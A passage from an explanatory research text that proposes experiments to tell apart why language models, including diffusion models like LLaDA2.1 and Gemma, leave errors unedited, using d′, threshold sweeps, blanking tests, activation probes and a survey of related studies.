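Real models may not match these numbers. When Laubrock varied the stated share of AI-written texts, base models adjusted their judgements too little for the new odds, and most post-trained models adjusted theirs too much. For this experiment, the direction of the change and the stability of d′ matter more than the size of the change. If model A began to edit 78% of wrong texts but still only 2% of correct ones, its d′ would rise to 2.83, suggesting that the stated costs had made it check more carefully.

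An experimenter can also change a model's willingness to revise by telling it that either it or another model wrote the text, while keeping the text and its place in the conversation fixed. Some of the texts should really come from another model, to separate the effect of the stated author from the effect of familiar wording. If the model is reluctant to revise only its own work, its criterion should fall when it is told that another model wrote the text.

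The amount of visible reasoning should also stay the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes two ways in which a longer record of checking steps could affect an AI overseer, a model that accepts or rejects recommendations. The record could make errors harder to detect, which would lower d′, or it could raise more doubt and make the overseer more likely to reject any recommendation, which would change the criterion. Comparing a bare answer from one author with a full solution from another would mix these effects with the effect of attribution.

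### Extra tests for diffusion models

In a diffusion model such as LLaDA2.1, the editing rule has a numerical threshold that experimenters can change directly. They can sweep it from high to low and count the edits to wrong and correct tokens, which gives the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each setting. For a single pass, they don't need to rerun the model, because its recorded probabilities determine which tokens each threshold would change.

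Some errors will remain at any threshold because the rule never replaces a token that is still the most likely one, even if the model is unsure of it. The experimenter should therefore also measure how well the visible token's probability separates errors from correct tokens, whether or not the program replaces them.

Yao ran threshold sweeps on school mathematics and four other benchmarks. Even with more aggressive editing, direct replacement did not match blanking doubtful tokens. However, Yao measured the accuracy of whole answers, not how many wrong and correct tokens the program changed. LLaDA2.1's two standard modes are even less suitable for this comparison. Bie and colleagues report that the small model's average score was 62.07 in the faster mode and 63.90 in the higher-quality mode. But the faster mode also wrote 5.34 tokens per pass instead of 3.12, so the two modes differ in the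 drafts they start with as well as in how they edit them.

Another test blanks out the suspect position and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. If the model now predicts 13 where it had kept 16, it had enough information to get the right answer, but seeing 16 stopped it from using that information. If it predicts 16 again, it probably lacks the right answer, or the surrounding text still leads it to 16. As with solving the problem again, a correct prediction doesn't show that the model had noticed the error.

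The experimenter can also leave the wrong token visible and blank other positions, so that the canvas no longer looks finished. For an editor trained on random corruption, a complete, fluent text may be evidence that errors are rare, as in the idealised calculation with Bayes' rule. Blanking the surrounding positions might therefore lead the editor to assign the wrong token a lower probability. If blanking only changes the criterion, correct tokens should lose probability too. If wrong tokens lose much more probability than correct ones, blanking probably removed misleading context.

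*CoDR* (2026) describes a method that divides written tokens into groups and tests them again. On school mathematics, choosing two groups at random instead of at regular intervals raised the average number of blanked tokens from 57.2 to 99.4 and lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 76.4%. The model can evidently become unsure of a token because of which neighbours are missing, so experimenters should use the same pattern of blanks around wrong and correct tokens.

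DiffusionGemma has no blanks, so random tokens would have to take their place. They would be a stronger sign that the canvas is unfinished, but could also mislead the model about the rest of the text.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the results to expect if a single explanation accounts for the unchanged errors.

| Explanation | Free editing | Report without editing | Forced location | Two-version choice | Most informative result |
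|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | Equal edit rates for wrong and correct text | Equal error reports for both | No better than the baseline | About 50% | d′ stays near 0 when the costs change |
| Reluctance | Few edits, mostly to wrong text | More errors reported than edited, if the reluctance concerns editing only | Well above the baseline | Well above 50% | Higher costs for missed errors lead to more edits at a similar d′ |
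| Failed repair | Wrong text stays or becomes wrong in another way | Accurate | Well above the baseline | Well above 50% | Required replacements are wrong even at the true location |
| Sampling noise | The same error stays in some runs and not in others | May vary between runs | May vary between runs | Above 50% over many runs | Repeated runs with the same input give different results |
| Detection of random corruption only | Edits to random tokens, few to plausible errors | The same difference | The same difference | High for random tokens, about 50% for plausible and own errors | The difference between error types remains when the criterion changes |

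Reluctance and failed repair produce similar results in several tests. A model with either problem can score high on the two-version choice, because the experimenter supplies the correct version. Requiring the model to replace the error separates the two, since a reluctant model should then correct it, whereas a model that can't repair it will write something else that is wrong. Tao's oracle test used the same logic, but the model was told only that its answer was wrong.

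The two can also occur together, since a model whose corrections usually fail has good reason to edit less. The experimenter can test this by offering a correct replacement that the model may accept or decline. If the model then edits many more of the errors, and still leaves correct text alone when offered a wrong replacement, it probably left the errors unchanged before because it lacked a good correction.

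Most models will probably fit more than one row. They might miss some errors, repair others only in some runs, and recognise a few that they can't correct. The experimenter should therefore calculate results separately for each kind of text and, if there are repeated runs, for each error.

### Other reasons for the same results

A warning such as "this text may contain a mistake" may start a new search for errors, so a model that finds an error after reading it may not have noticed the error before. Comparing warned and unwarned models is therefore not enough to show that the unwarned model knew about the error and didn't report it.

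To keep a warning from affecting the activations being measured, an experimenter can put it after the answer and read the activations in between. This works because a left-to-right model can't use later text when it computes activations for earlier text. Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B, reading activations at the line break between its answer and the request to verify it. Among Gemma's wrong answers, a probe on these activations separated those Gemma would later reject from those it would accept with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of behavioural signals. Much of the information behind Gemma's verdict was therefore present before the request.

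Planted errors may look unnatural. Using a wrong digit instead of a random word helps, but an error that seems plausible to a person may not be one the model would make. The best source is the model's own wrong answers from other runs. If the experimenter puts such an answer back after exactly the same preceding text, a left-to-right model without steering computes essentially the same activations as when it wrote the answer. A set of planted errors then differs from a set of the model's own errors only in which mistakes it includes. This doesn't hold if the original run included hidden reasoning that is missing from the new prompt.

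Probes may detect information that the model does not use. For example, Laubrock found that probes could distinguish true and false statements containing "not" almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect this distinction.

Kumaran and colleagues checked for this by changing the activations. They replaced the representation of Gemma's answer with an average over other answers, which reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 30 brought it back to 0.89, so the information there could influence the verdict. Probes could also predict the verdict at two slightly later positions, but restoring the activations there had no effect, so the information at those positions apparently could not influence it.

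### Which parts researchers have run

The closest existing experiment is also by Kumaran and colleagues. They showed Gemma four answers to each of 1,929 trivia questions: its own, a plausible wrong one, an obviously wrong one on a related topic, and one from an unrelated subject. Gemma judged each answer and then answered the question itself. This experiment covers the condition where the model reports errors without editing and part of the condition where it edits freely, and it uses the same questions for every error type.

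The comparison of Gemma's own errors with planted ones is less well controlled. Gemma's d′ was 1.67 for its own errors in the main experiment, where the prompt called the text "Your answer". Its d′ was 2.57 or higher for the planted answers, which the prompt called "The candidate's answer". Some of the difference could come from the label. The planted answers may also differ from Gemma's own mistakes because GPT-4o wrote them.

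Researchers have tested forced location on mathematical solutions as well as on altered chains of thought. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* describes three versions of the test, in which the model gets no reference, a correct solution, or a corrected form of the faulty solution. The third is close to showing the original and altered texts side by side, but the model has to find the faulty step instead of choosing the better text.

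Several of the manipulations have been tried only on related tasks. Laubrock varied the stated odds, but for judgements about who wrote a text. Khullar's group varied the stated author of code patches, but asked for ratings rather than edits. Yao compared editing thresholds and blanked doubtful tokens in LLaDA2.1, but on errors whose locations were unknown.

None of these studies gives a model all four tests on the same matched texts. None tells the model the penalties for missed errors and needless edits, or tests whether a planted error becomes easier to detect when the rest of a diffusion model's canvas looks unfinished. The easiest missing test to run is probably asking a model to choose between its own wrong solution and a minimally corrected copy, since this needs no access to activations and so works with proprietary models.
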